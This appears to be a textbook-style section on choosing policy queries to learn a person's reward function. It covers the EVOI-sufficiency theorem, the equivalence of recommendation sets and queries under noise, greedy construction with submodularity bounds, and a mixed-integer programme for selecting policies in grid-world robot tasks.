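In the Safe and Risky example, a policy query was worth far more than any trajectory query. But a system could also ask about single rewards, thresholds, features of the behaviour, or anything else with a fixed number of answers. Cohn and colleagues proved in 2014 that a system with only one question to ask can ignore these alternatives, because for any finite set of policies, any belief and any $k\ge 2$, the best $k$-response policy query has an EVOI at least as high as that of any other $k$-response query. They state the result for decisions in general and call the set of decision queries *EVOI-sufficient*.

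### Turning any question into a policy query

Consider again the robotic car that asks whether its passenger would rather arrive ten minutes earlier or save a dollar. If she prefers the ten minutes, the car will take the toll road, and otherwise the free one. It could instead ask her which road to take, and usually the result would be the same. But suppose she would happily pay a dollar to save ten minutes, but dislikes the toll road because of its long tunnel. She would say she prefers the ten minutes, and the car would take the toll road, even though she would have chosen the free road if asked directly.

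The same reasoning applies to every question. A question with $k$ answers can lead to at most $k$ different policies, so at best she gets whichever of those policies is best under her reward function. She gets that policy if the system asks her to choose among them.

To prove this, let $q$ be any question with $k$ answers, and let $\pi_j$ be the policy that the system would adopt after answer $j$. The *improvement step* replaces $q$ with the noiseless policy query $q'$, "Which of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ is best?" By Bayes' rule, $P(j;\psi)\,\psi(r_i\mid j)=P(j\mid r_i)\,\psi(r_i)$, so the EPU of the original question is

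$$\mathrm{EPU}(q,\psi)=\sum_j P(j;\psi)\,V^{\pi_j}_{\psi\mid j}=\sum_i \psi(r_i)\sum_j P(j\mid r_i)\,V^{\pi_j}_{r_i}.$$

The inner sum is what she gets on average if $r_i$ is her true reward function. It is a weighted average of the values of the $k$ policies, because the probabilities of the answers add up to 1. An average can't exceed the largest of the values, so

$$\mathrm{EPU}(q,\psi)\le \sum_i \psi(r_i)\,\max_j V^{\pi_j}_{r_i}.$$

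The right-hand side is the average value she would get if she named the best of the $k$ policies and the system carried it out. A system that asks $q'$ can always do this, and it may do better if her answer leads it to choose a policy outside the set. Hence $\mathrm{EPU}(q,\psi)\le\mathrm{EPU}(q',\psi)$, so for every question there is a policy query that is at least as good. There are finitely many policy queries with $k$ options, so the best of them is at least as good as any question of any kind.

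If two answers lead to the same policy, $q'$ has fewer than $k$ options, and the system can add any other policies until it has $k$. Her answers are noiseless, so an extra option never lowers the value of the option she chooses.

Cohn and colleagues give a longer proof, in which they group the reward functions that rank the policies in the same order and make the comparison within each group. The shorter proof above follows an argument that Viappiani and Boutilier use for choices from a set of options. Both proofs require a finite number of policies, but the possible reward functions can form a continuum.

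The proof makes no assumption about the subject of $q$ or how reliably she answers it, so it covers trajectory queries with noisy answers. In the Safe and Risky example, the improvement step replaces the comparison of the middling and bad outcomes with "Safe or Risky?", which raises the EPU from 5.047 to 6 if she answers the new question without error.

### Where the improvement step stalls

In the running example with policies A, B and C, suppose the system asks "Is it $r_1$?" If the answer is yes, the system adopts A and gets 11. If the answer is no, the other three candidates are equally likely, and C has the highest average value, 6.67. The EPU is $\tfrac14\cdot 11+\tfrac34\cdot 6.67=7.75$. The improvement step turns the question into "A or C?" The table gives the policy the system adopts under each reward candidate, and its value.

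| Question | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it $r_1$?" | A, 11 | C, 0 | C, 10 | C, 10 | 7.75 |
| "A or C?" | A, 11 | A, 1 | A, 11 | C, 10 | 8.25 |
| "B or C?" | B, 10 | B, 10 | C, 10 | C, 10 | 10 |

The new question gains a point under $r_2$ and another under $r_3$, where the "no" answer had committed the system to the worse of its two policies.

A second improvement step returns "A or C?" again, because policy A is still the best choice after the answer "A", and C is the best choice after "C". But "B or C?" is worth 10. The step doesn't find it because it compares A and B only under $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the candidates for which she now answers "A". Under those candidates, A averages 7.67 and B averages 6.67. This comparison ignores that if B replaced A, a person with $r_3$ would switch to C and get 10.

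Viappiani and Boutilier's *query iteration* searches for a question by repeating the step until nothing changes. The value of the question never falls, but the search can end at a question that is not the best. It can even end with only the policy that the system would have adopted without asking, which leaves no choice to ask about. If all values are non-negative, the set of $k$ policies where the search stops is worth at least $1/k$ as much as the best set. This guarantee is weak because acting without asking also meets it.

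The theorem doesn't depend on the search. With three policies, there are only three pairs to check. "A or B?" and "A or C?" are worth 8.25 each, and "B or C?" is worth 10. So no two-answer question on any subject can be worth more than 10 in this example, even though there are infinitely many such questions.

### Good options make good questions

Viappiani and Boutilier came to policy queries from the design of recommender systems. An online shop that displays three laptops is making a recommendation, because the customer may buy one of them, and also asking a question, because her choice reveals something about what she wants. In the first version of their result, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), they showed that these two purposes do not conflict for a single question, even though the best laptops to offer might seem too similar for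 her choice to reveal much.

They measure a set $S$ as a recommendation by its expected utility of selection (EUS), the average value of the option she picks:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(S,\psi)=\sum_i \psi(r_i)\sum_{\pi\in S}P(\pi\mid r_i)\,V^{\pi}_{r_i}$$

If her answers are noiseless, the inner sum is the value of the best option in $S$ under $r_i$. The EPU of the same set differs only in that the system may do something other than what she picked, so the EUS is never higher than the EPU.

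Let $S^*$ be a set of $k$ policies with the highest EUS, let $S$ be any other set of $k$, and let $T(S)$ be the set that the improvement step puts in place of $S$. With noiseless answers,

$$\mathrm{EPU}(S)\le \mathrm{EUS}(T(S))\le \mathrm{EUS}(S^*)\le \mathrm{EPU}(S^*).$$

The first inequality is the one from the proof above, the second holds because $S^*$ has the highest EUS, and the third holds because EUS never exceeds EPU. So the best set to offer is also a best set to ask about. Substituting $S^*$ for $S$ shows that its EUS and EPU are equal. If another policy were better than the one she picked after some answer, the EPU of $S^*$ would be higher than its EUS. So after this query, the policy she picks is the best one to follow. In the running example, $S^*$ consists of B and C, and its EUS and EPU are both 10.

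The converse does not hold. One of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples has four laptops and a customer who is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a traveller, who cares only about battery life.

| Laptop | Video editor | Traveller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast, short battery life | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Moderate, faster | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Moderate, longer-lasting | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
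| Slow, very long battery life | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |

Her choice from any pair reveals which kind of customer she is, so all six pairs have an EPU of 1. Their EUS ranges from 0.6 for the two moderate laptops to 1 for the two extreme ones. A shop that displays the two laptops with the highest average value, as many systems do, therefore offers her the worst pair. If she picks the faster of the moderate laptops, the shop learns that she is a video editor and should recommend the very fast one, which it did not display. In every set with the highest EUS, the option picked is the best decision. The example shows that this is not true of every set with the highest EPU, so Cohn and colleagues are wrong to infer that it holds for every optimal decision query.

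Being able to act directly on the user's choice is useful when users can leave at any time. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) argues that a recommender system needs no separate phases for asking and recommending, and can let the user decide when to stop. Its proof rules out a trade-off between exploration (learning what the user wants) and exploitation (acting on what the system already knows) only for the next question, so the subtitle's claim that there is no such trade-off is too broad. A system that expects to ask several questions may still gain by first showing options that are less good but more informative in combination with later ones.

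The equivalence also reduces computation, because calculating the EUS requires only the values of the options in the set, with no new planning after each possible answer. In Viappiani and Boutilier's experiments, finding the exact best set from a database of 187 items took 1,815 seconds with EPU and 405 seconds with EUS. With 506 items, it took two weeks with EPU and two days with EUS. Two days is still too long, so in practice systems build the set greedily.

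If answers are noiseless, the system also doesn't need to ask about hypothetical options, which it could describe but not carry out. Suppose it invents a policy D that is worth 20 under $r_1$ and $r_2$ and nothing otherwise. The question "D or C?" splits the reward candidates exactly as "B or C?" does, and since the system can't adopt D, the EPU is again 10. In general, the improvement step replaces every option with a policy that the system can adopt and never lowers the EPU, so questions about hypothetical options are never better than the best question about real ones. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this important in practice, because behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

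### When the person makes mistakes

Cohn and colleagues define a decision query as noiseless, so their theorem compares a perfectly answered policy query with other queries. A person who finds policies hard to judge may do better with an easier question. If she answers "B or C?" with an error rate of $e$, its EPU is $10(1-e)$, as long as this is above 6. If she would choose wrongly more than 20% of the time but could answer "Is policy A worth more than 5?" without error, the system should ask this threshold question, whose EPU is 8.

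Viappiani and Boutilier study the narrower problem of whether the best set to offer is still the best set to ask about when she makes the same kind of mistake in both cases. Under constant noise it is, with one small change. The EPU of a set is again a weighted average of the values of the policies that follow her answers, with weight $1-(k-1)\beta$ on one of them and $\beta$ on each of the others. That average is highest when the largest weight falls on the best of these policies, as it does when she chooses among them directly. So the first inequality in the chain above still holds.

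With noise, the set may need to have fewer than $k$ options, because each extra option gives her another way to choose wrongly. Adding A to the set of B and C would raise its value from 10 to 10.5 without noise, but with $\beta=0.1$ it lowers the value from 9 to 8.95, because she then makes a mistake 20% of the time. So the equivalence holds for sets of at most $k$ options. It also holds for sets of exactly $k$ if the system may list the same option twice, as the 2011 paper points out.

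With logistic noise the equivalence is only approximate, and the size of the error depends on how much her mistakes can cost. Suppose two options differ in value by $z$. She picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\gamma z})$ and then loses $z$, so her expected loss is

$$\frac{z}{1+e^{\gamma z}}.$$

The expected loss is small when $z$ is small, because each mistake matters little, and when $z$ is large, because mistakes are rare. If we let $y=\gamma z$ and set the derivative of the expected loss to zero, we get $(y-1)e^{y}=1$, or equivalently $(y-1)e^{y-1}=1/e$. We can solve this with the *Lambert function* $W$, where $W(c)$ is the number $w$ for which $we^{w}=c$. The expected loss is greatest at $y=1+W(1/e)\approx 1.279$, where she errs about 22% of the time, and its maximum is $W(1/e)/\gamma\approx 0.279/\gamma$.

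For $k$ options, the worst case is one good option and $k-1$ equally bad ones, and the maximum loss is

$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{\gamma}\,W\!\Big(\frac{k-1}{e}\Big).$$

The bound is $0.463/\gamma$ for three options and about $1.10/\gamma$ for ten. For two options it is $0.279/\gamma$, which is small relative to her precision. If two options differed in value by that amount, she would pick the worse one 43% of the time.

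Logistic noise adds one inequality to the chain. By the same averaging argument, the EPU of any set $S$ under logistic noise is at most the noiseless EUS of $T(S)$. The noiseless EUS of $T(S)$ exceeds its EUS under logistic noise by at most $\Delta_k$, and the latter is at most the highest EUS under logistic noise. So the best set to offer has an EPU within $\Delta_k$ of the best query's.

Viappiani and Boutilier show that the two sets can differ, using an example of five items with two features each. The person's weight on the first feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the rest goes to the second. Three of the pairs are enough to show the difference. They use the items $x_1=(0.35,\,0.68)$, $x_2=(0.9,\,0.2)$, $x_3=(0,\,0.75)$ and $x_4=(1,\,0)$. Each cell gives the EUS followed by the EPU.

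| Pair | Noiseless | Logistic, $\gamma=10$ | Logistic, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2$ | 0.662, 0.672 | 0.647, 0.653 | 0.555, 0.555 |
| $x_1,x_4$ | 0.674, 0.674 | 0.662, 0.662 | 0.544, 0.560 |
| $x_3,x_4$ | 0.661, 0.669 | 0.651, 0.662 | 0.502, 0.570 |

With no noise or mild noise, $x_1$ and $x_4$ are the best pair both to offer and to ask about. At $\gamma=1$, the best pair to offer is $x_1$ and $x_2$, with an EPU of 0.555, but the best pair to ask about is $x_3$ and $x_4$, with an EPU of 0.570. Because $x_3$ and $x_4$ are opposites, their values can differ by as much as 1, so her choice between them is relatively informative. But her answer still leaves too much doubt to recommend either one safely. If she picks $x_4$, the system should recommend the less extreme $x_2$, and if she picks $x_3$, it should recommend $x_1$.

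The difference of 0.015 is well within the bound of 0.279, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. The best item without asking is worth 0.55, and even exact knowledge of her weights would add only about 0.13, less than half the bound. Measured by EVOI, the best pair to offer gains 0.005 and the best pair to ask about gains 0.020, so a system that relied on the equivalence and asked about the first pair would lose three quarters of the possible benefit. At $\gamma=10$ the bound is 0.028 and the best query gains 0.112, so the guarantee is useful. In general, its usefulness depends on how large $1/\gamma$ is compared with what the system can gain by asking.

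Logistic noise also weakens the argument against hypothetical options. In the running example with $\gamma=0.1$, she answers "B or C?" wrongly 27% of the time, and the EPU is 7.31. If the system could ask about hypothetical versions of B and C with all their values multiplied by ten, she would almost never err, and the EPU would be nearly 10. This works only if exaggerating the options makes people more accurate, as the logistic model assumes.

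Later work extends the result to *Bayesian optimisation*, in which a system searches a large, often continuous space of designs with as few trials as possible. For example, a person might walk with two settings of a robotic exoskeleton and report which was more comfortable. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) covers questions with two options, and Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, extend the analysis to any number of options. They choose the set of options with the highest noiseless EUS, even when they expect mistaken answers. Without noise, this set is a best question, as before. With logistic noise, its EPU falls short of the best noiseless EPU by at most $\Delta_k$, the same bound as Viappiani and Boutilier's.

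Ignoring the noise when choosing the options simplifies the calculation and can also give a better question. In the five-item example at $\gamma=1$, this rule selects $x_1$ and $x_4$, whose EPU of 0.560 is higher than that of the pair with the best noisy EUS. In tests with moderate logistic noise, two options per question and up to 150 questions, Astudillo and colleagues found that their method outperformed its competitors on all but one problem. The theorem covers only one question at a time, but these tests are evidence that the rule also works when a system applies it repeatedly.

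### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem applies to a system that asks one question and then acts. It fails for policy queries once the system can ask several questions in sequence, even if the person makes no mistakes.

It also compares only questions with the same number of answers, and assumes they all take the person the same time and effort. In the running example, "Which of the four reward functions is yours?" has an EPU of 10.5, more than any choice between two policies, but it has four answers. "B or C?" is worth 2 points more than the threshold question about A. If comparing two whole policies takes enough extra time and effort to outweigh those 2 points, the threshold question is the better choice.

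To calculate an EPU, the system needs a response model and a belief, and either can be wrong. In that case, the policy query with the highest EUS has an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover. If the person answers without error and the system carries out her choice, she gets the best of the options on offer whatever her reward function is, even if it isn't among the system's candidates. Suppose that B is really worth 7 to her and C only 3, which fits none of the four candidates. If the system asks "B or C?", she picks B and gets 7, but if it asks "Is it $r_1$?", she truthfully says no, and the system adopts C, which gives her only 3. A wrong belief can still lead the system to offer poor options, but it does no further harm after she has answered.

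The assumption that she can evaluate a whole policy is much harder to satisfy. Cohn (2016), in his doctoral thesis *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, concedes that the result is directly useful only where people can easily answer decision queries. Where they can't, he starts from the best policy query and looks for a question they can answer that reveals as much as possible about how they would answer that query.

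The theorem proves that policy queries are sufficient but not that they are necessary, so an easier kind of question might also be enough. Cohn conjectures that policy queries are necessary if nothing is known about the structure of the problem. He expects that for every decision query there is some problem in which it is better than every other question with the same number of answers. He leaves open whether easier questions could be enough in more structured problems, such as those where a decision's value is a weighted sum of its features.

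## Building a policy query greedily and how close it comes to the best

With three policies, a system can find the best two-option question by checking all three pairs. Finding the best three options out of 506 the same way would require checking 21,464,520 sets. The search time grows in proportion to $m^k$, where $m$ is the number of available options and $k$ is the number in the question. Price and Messinger showed that the problem is NP-complete if $k$ can grow too, so probably no exact method is fast for large sets.

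Greedy construction starts with the policy the system would adopt without asking, then repeatedly adds the policy that most increases the expected utility of selection (EUS), until the set has $k$ policies. The system can use EUS to build a query because the best set to offer is also a best set to ask about. The construction takes time proportional to $k^2m$, where $m$ is the number of candidate policies. Picking three options out of 506 requires scoring 1,515 sets. In tests by Viappiani and Boutilier, an exact search for the best three of 187 rental homes took 98 seconds, and greedy construction took 0.07 seconds.

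Greedy construction never removes an option, so it can miss the best query. In the running example, it starts with A, which has the highest average value. Adding either B or C then raises the EUS from 6 to 8.25, so the system asks "A or B?" or "A or C?" and misses "B or C?", which has an EUS of 10. How far the greedy query can fall short of the best one depends on how the EUS of a set grows as options are added.

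### Diminishing returns

If her answers are noiseless, a person with reward function $r$ gets the value of the best policy in the set. When the system adds a policy $\pi$ to a set $S$, she gains

$$\max\Big(V_r^{\pi}-\max_{\pi'\in S}V_r^{\pi'},\;0\Big).$$

This gain is never negative, so EUS is *monotone*: adding a policy can't lower it. The gain also can't grow as the set gets larger, because each extra policy can only raise the value that $\pi$ has to beat. Both facts hold for every reward function, so they also hold for the average over the belief. EUS is therefore *submodular*, which means that for any set $S$ contained in a larger set $Q$,

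$$\mathrm{EUS}(S\cup\{\pi\})-\mathrm{EUS}(S)\;\ge\;\mathrm{EUS}(Q\cup\{\pi\})-\mathrm{EUS}(Q).$$

For example, policy C is worth 5 by itself but adds only 2.25 to a set that contains A. Under $r_3$, A already gives her 11, so C helps her only under $r_4$.

Submodularity also reduces computation. A policy's gain in one round is an upper limit on its gain in every later round, so the system can sort the policies by their old gains and recompute them from the top of the list. It can stop once the best new gain exceeds the next old one. Viappiani and Boutilier note that this often leaves very few sets to score after the first round.

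More importantly, submodularity limits how far greedy construction can fall behind. Let $f$ be the noiseless EUS, $S^*$ the best set of $k$ policies and $S_i$ the greedy set after $i$ additions. Suppose the system could add all of $S^*$ to $S_i$ at once. The combined set would be worth at least $f(S^*)$, because $f$ is monotone. By submodularity, the total gain would be no more than the sum of the gains from adding each of the $k$ policies separately. None of those gains exceeds the gain from the policy that greedy construction adds next, so

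$$f(S^*)-f(S_i)\;\le\;k\,\big[f(S_{i+1})-f(S_i)\big].$$

Each addition therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. An empty set is worth 0, so the gap is $f(S^*)$ at the start, and after $k$ additions at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of it remains:

$$f(S_k)\;\ge\;\Big[1-\Big(\frac{k-1}{k}\Big)^{k}\Big]f(S^*).$$

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this bound for monotone submodular functions in 1978, and Viappiani and Boutilier applied it to recommendation sets in 2010. The same bound holds for EPU, because the highest EUS equals the highest EPU and the EPU of a set is never below its EUS. With two options, a greedy query has at least 75% of the highest possible EPU. As $k$ grows, the guaranteed share falls towards $1-1/e$, or about 63%. In the running example, the greedy query achieves 82.5%.

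The proof also requires that no policy has a negative value. Otherwise the best set can be worth more than the sum of its policies' average values, and the inequality fails for the empty set.

### The share of the benefit

A bound on EPU counts points that the system would get without asking. In the running example, the greedy query has an EPU of 8.25, but 6 of those points come from policy A, which the system would adopt anyway. The greedy query therefore has an EVOI of 2.25, which is 56% of the best query's EVOI of 4. The 2014 paper by Cohn and colleagues states the guarantee as a bound on EVOI, which would make this figure at least 75%, but the bound holds for EPU and not for EVOI.

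Percentages of EPU also depend on where the zero point lies, but EVOI does not. If every value in the example were 90 points higher, the greedy query would have an EPU of 98.25 out of 100, and greedy construction would look almost perfect. If every value were 6 points lower, its EPU would be 2.25 out of 4, which is below the 75% bound because some values would then be negative.

The bound can be lower than what the system can already achieve without asking a query. For example, if the best policy is worth 8 without one and the best query has an EPU of 10, the bound guarantees an EPU of only 7.5.

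The same argument gives a correct bound on EVOI, worked out here because neither Viappiani and Boutilier nor Cohn and colleagues state one. The first option is the policy $\pi_0$ that the system would adopt without asking. With only $\pi_0$ in the set, the gap to the best set is exactly the EVOI of the best query. Each of the remaining $k-1$ additions closes at least $1/k$ of the gap, so

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(S_k)\;\ge\;\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^{k-1}\Big]\,\mathrm{EVOI}(S^*).$$

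| Options | Guaranteed share of the best EPU | Guaranteed share of the best EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Very many | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The EVOI bound holds even when values are negative, because its proof does not start from the empty set. When all values are non-negative, it also implies the EPU bound. The best policy alone is then worth at least $1/k$ of the best EPU, since the largest of $k$ non-negative values is never more than their sum. Asking the query can therefore add at most $1-1/k$ of the best EPU. Greedy construction can miss at most a share $(1-1/k)^{k-1}$ of the EVOI, and multiplying the two gives $(1-1/k)^k$, the same shortfall as in the EPU bound.

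For two options, no better proof could raise the 50%. Consider three equally likely reward candidates and three policies:

| Policy | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Left | 200 | 0 | 99 | 99.7 |
| Right | 0 | 199 | 0 | 66.3 |

Greedy construction starts with Plain and adds Left, which raises the EPU slightly more than Right would. If she answers "Plain", that rules out $r_1$. Plain is still worth 100 and Right averages 99.5, so the system keeps Plain. This question has an EPU of 133.3 and an EVOI of 33.3. The question "Left or Right?" has an EPU of 166 and an EVOI of 66, so greedy construction achieves 50.5% of that EVOI. Moving the 99 and the 199 closer to 100 and 200 brings the share arbitrarily close to 50%.

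One remedy is to allow another option. A greedy query with $k+1$ options makes $k$ additions after $\pi_0$, and each closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap in EVOI to the best $k$-option query. A greedy query with three options therefore has at least 75% of the EVOI of the best query with two. In the running example, the greedy three-option query includes all the policies and has an EVOI of 4.5, more than any two-option query has.

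Another remedy is to apply the improvement step to the finished query. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with four laptops and two types of customer, greedy construction picks a moderate laptop and then an extreme one, for an EUS of 0.8. One improvement step replaces this pair with the two extreme laptops, which have an EUS of 1. But the step can't improve "A or C?" in the running example, so a worst-case bound is still needed.

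Greedy queries usually do much better than the worst case. In Viappiani and Boutilier's simulations with the 187 rental homes, greedily chosen pairs led 30 simulated users to good homes almost as fast as the best pairs did.

### When the person makes mistakes

Under constant noise, adding an option can lower EUS. If the new option is the best in the set, the user gains the improvement times the probability that she picks correctly. Otherwise she loses the amount by which it falls short of the best option, times the probability $\beta$ of picking any particular wrong option. Both effects become less favourable as the set grows, so EUS is still submodular. But it is no longer monotone, and the argument above fails because it requires the combined set to be worth at least as much as $S^*$.

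Viappiani and Boutilier therefore use a randomised greedy method by Buchbinder and colleagues, which at each step picks at random among the $k$ options with the largest gains. On average over these random choices, it achieves at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the best EUS and EPU. For two options this guarantee adds nothing, because the system gets at least 50% without asking, provided values are non-negative.

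When mistakes are rare, a simpler argument, also worked out here, gives a better bound. Suppose the system builds its query greedily as if she never erred. She picks the best option with probability $1-(k-1)\beta$, so with non-negative values she gets at least that share of the noiseless EUS. Noise also can't raise the EUS of the best set. The greedy query is therefore worth at least

$$\big[1-(k-1)\beta\big]\Big[1-\Big(\frac{k-1}{k}\Big)^{k}\Big]$$

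of the best one, which is 67.5% for two options and $\beta=0.1$. In the running example with this noise, "A or B?" has an EPU of 7.7 and "B or C?" has 9, so the actual share is 86%. The share of the EVOI is again much lower, at 1.7 out of 3, or 57%.

With logistic noise, EUS isn't even submodular, so Viappiani and Boutilier again build the query as if the answers were noiseless and then subtract $\Delta_k$, the largest loss that mistakes could cause. The greedy query has at least

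$$1-\Big(\frac{k-1}{k}\Big)^{k}-\frac{\Delta_k}{f(S^*)}$$

of the best EPU. In the running example, where $f(S^*)=10$ and $\Delta_2\approx 0.279/\gamma$, the guaranteed share is 72% if $\gamma=1$ but only 47% if $\gamma=0.1$. The system can again get more than that without asking.

The guarantee is weak, but ignoring the noise while building the query seems to do little harm. In simulations, Viappiani and Boutilier found no advantage in maximising the EUS with logistic noise instead of the noiseless EUS. Noise does limit how many options are worth offering. When they simulated very noisy choices among the rental homes, the EUS of the greedy set peaked at eight options and then slowly declined.

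### Policies too numerous to list

Greedy construction still has to score every available option in each round. A shop can do this for 506 items, but a robot has too many possible policies to score. A grid of 150 cells with three possible moves in each allows $3^{150}$ policies, more than $10^{71}$. Zhang and colleagues found a way to pick the next policy without listing them.

The method describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the expected counts $x(s,a)$ of each action in each state. The value of a policy is linear in these counts, and the grid has only 450 of them, one for each pair of cell and move. Any set of non-negative counts describes a real policy as long as the expected number of visits to each state equals the expected number of arrivals there.

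Let $b_r$ be the value, under reward candidate $r$, of the best policy already in the query. The next policy should maximise the average of $\max(V_r^{\pi}-b_r,\,0)$ over the candidates. Zhang and colleagues write this as a *mixed-integer linear programme*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_r \psi(r)\,y_r\\
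\text{subject to}\quad & y_r \le \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-b_r+M(1-z_r) && \text{for every } r\\
& y_r \le M z_r && \text{for every } r\\
& \sum_{a}x(s',a)=\delta(s',s_0)+\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,T(s,a,s') && \text{for every } s'\\
& x(s,a)\ge 0 && \text{for every } s,a\\
& z_r\in\{0,1\} && \text{for every } r
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is the average of $y_r$, the gain if $r$ is the true reward function. The variable $z_r$ is a switch, and $M$ is a number larger than any possible difference in value.

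The two constraints on $y_r$ replace the maximum in the gain. If the switch $z_r$ is 1, the first constraint limits $y_r$ to at most the new policy's margin over $b_r$, and the second has no effect because $M is so large. If $z_r$ is 0, the second constraint limits $y_r$ to at most 0, and the first has no effect. The solver maximises $y_r$, so it sets $z_r$ to 1 where the new policy beats the old ones and to 0 where it loses. Without the switches, a linear programme would have to count the losses too, even though a person never suffers them because she can pick one of the old policies.

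The equation for each state $s'$ sets visits equal to arrivals. The term $\delta(s',s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and the last sum counts the expected arrivals from other states. Once the solver has found $x$, the robot can compute the policy from it. The probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the visits to the state.

In the running example, which has a single state, $x$ consists of three probabilities, one for each of A, B and C. After the system has chosen A, the values to beat are 11, 1, 11 and 1. If only the switch for $r_2$ is on, B is the best choice and gains 9 under $r_2$, an average of 2.25. If only the switch for $r_4$ is on, C is the best choice, also with an average gain of 2.25. If both switches are on, the best average gain is only 2, because no policy does well under both candidates.

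With the switches fixed, the problem is an ordinary linear programme whose size depends on the number of states and actions. The switches make it hard because $n$ reward candidates allow $2^n$ combinations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the running time is polynomial in the number of state-action pairs but, in the worst case, combinatorial in the number of candidates. A solver can easily handle the 1,024 combinations that ten candidates allow. For problems with many candidates, the researchers suggest trying approximations such as *policy gradient* methods, which improve a policy through small adjustments.

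### What the options in a best query look like

For fixed switches, the solver looks for the policy with the highest average value over the candidates whose switches are on. So every policy it adds is optimal for the mean reward of some subset of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues prove the same of the policies in an optimal recommendation set.

To see why, take a set with the highest EUS and group the reward candidates by the policy the person would pick under each. Suppose one of these policies isn't optimal for its group's mean reward. Replacing it with an optimal one would raise the group's average value, even if the person picked the replacement under every candidate in the group. Her choices for the other groups could stay the same, so the EUS would rise. That contradicts the assumption that the set already had the highest EUS. The theorem applies only to policies she would pick under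 some candidate, since a policy she would never pick adds nothing to the EUS and can be anything.

In the running example, the best set is B and C. Policy B is optimal for the mean of $r_1$ and $r_2$, and C for the mean of $r_3$ and $r_4$.

The theorem reduces the policies that need to be considered to at most $2^n-1$, one for each non-empty subset of the $n$ reward candidates. The proof also implies an exact search, in which the system divides the reward candidates into $k$ groups in every possible way, finds the best policy for each group and keeps the division with the highest total. Ten reward candidates can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, so an exact search is practical. With 30 there are more than 500 million ways, and greedy construction becomes necessary.

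### A test on a small grid

Zhang and colleagues tested greedy policy queries on a 5 × 30 grid with randomly placed rocks. A robot starts in the middle of the southern edge and can move north, north-east or north-west. With probability 0.05, it instead moves in one of these directions at random. They divided the rocks into ten groups and gave the robot ten equally likely reward candidates, each rewarding it for collecting the rocks in one group and subtracting a point for any other rock it collects.

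The experiment used three reward settings. In the first, every wanted rock was worth 1 point. In the second, wanted rocks were worth 2 points under half of the candidates and 1 under the rest. In the third, they were worth 5 points under a single candidate and 1 under all others. The robot could ask one question with two options, and a simulated operator answered without error.

A robot that can't ask a query should avoid rocks, because their mean reward is negative. In the first setting, one candidate in ten rewards any given rock and the other nine penalise it, so its mean reward is $-0.8$. Even the 5-point rocks in the third setting have a mean reward of $-0.4$. Greedy construction therefore starts with a policy that avoids rocks where it can, then adds one that collects some of them. The 75% bound on EPU doesn't apply here because policies can have negative values, but the 50% bound on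 EVOI does.

The researchers compared greedy construction with an exhaustive search for the best query and with random sampling. The sampling method drew 10 or 50 policy queries and kept the one with the highest EUS. It used only policies that are optimal for the mean reward of a random subset of candidates, as the theorem suggests.

Greedy construction took considerably less time than any of the other methods, and the EVOI of its queries was comparable. It beat the best of 10 samples in every setting. In the third setting it also beat the best of 50 and matched the optimal query. The best query in that setting separates the candidate with the 5-point rocks from all the others, and a random sample is unlikely to contain a policy that collects those few rocks. Greedy construction probably does so well here because avoiding rocks is a good option for all the other candidates, so the policy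 it chooses first is still useful in the final query.

The paper compares greedy and optimal queries for ten candidates, but later contradicts this by stating that the researchers could find the optimal query by exhaustive search only when there were five. With five candidates, the gap was also small. The experiment is encouraging, but it covers only small problems in which the operator is always right and every candidate assigns rocks in much the same way. A problem like the one with Plain, Left and Right would be a harder test.

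### Why the guarantee fails for trajectories

Building trajectory queries in the same way, one trajectory at a time, can fail. Suppose a household robot must put toys either in a chest or on a shelf. Averaged over its runs, each policy is worth 10 to the owner if it puts the toys where she wants them and 1 if it doesn't. The robot considers both preferences equally likely, so if it acts without asking, its expected value is 5.5.

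The robot has recorded three runs. In one the toys end up in the chest, in another on the shelf, and in the last the robot knocks over a lamp and puts nothing away. If the owner compares the chest run with the shelf run, her answer shows which she wants, and the query has an EPU of 10 and an EVOI of 4.5. If she compares either of these with the lamp run, she rejects the lamp run whatever she wants, so the EVOI is 0.

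A question with only one option reveals nothing, so all three runs tie for first choice and greedy construction may start with the lamp run. Every pair that includes the lamp run is worthless. The gain from adding a run can also increase as the set grows, so the value is not submodular. For example, adding the shelf run gains nothing when the set contains only the lamp run, but gains 4.5 when it also contains the chest run.

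EPU isn't submodular for policies either, because the first option never increases it. The guarantee comes from EUS, which works as a substitute because the system can adopt the policy that the person picks. This substitute fails for trajectories. Suppose the robot has also recorded a lucky run in which a visitor helped and the house ended up spotless, worth 20 to the owner either way. Any pair that contains this run has the highest possible EUS, but she always picks the lucky run, so the EVOI is 0. The robot could adopt a policy that won every comparison, but it can't repeat the lucky run because it can't make a visitor help.

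If nothing is random and every trajectory covers the whole task, choosing a trajectory amounts to choosing a policy, so the guarantee for greedy construction holds again. It doesn't carry over to short clips or random environments. Viappiani and Boutilier mention that Akrour and colleagues used EUS to choose pairs of trajectories.

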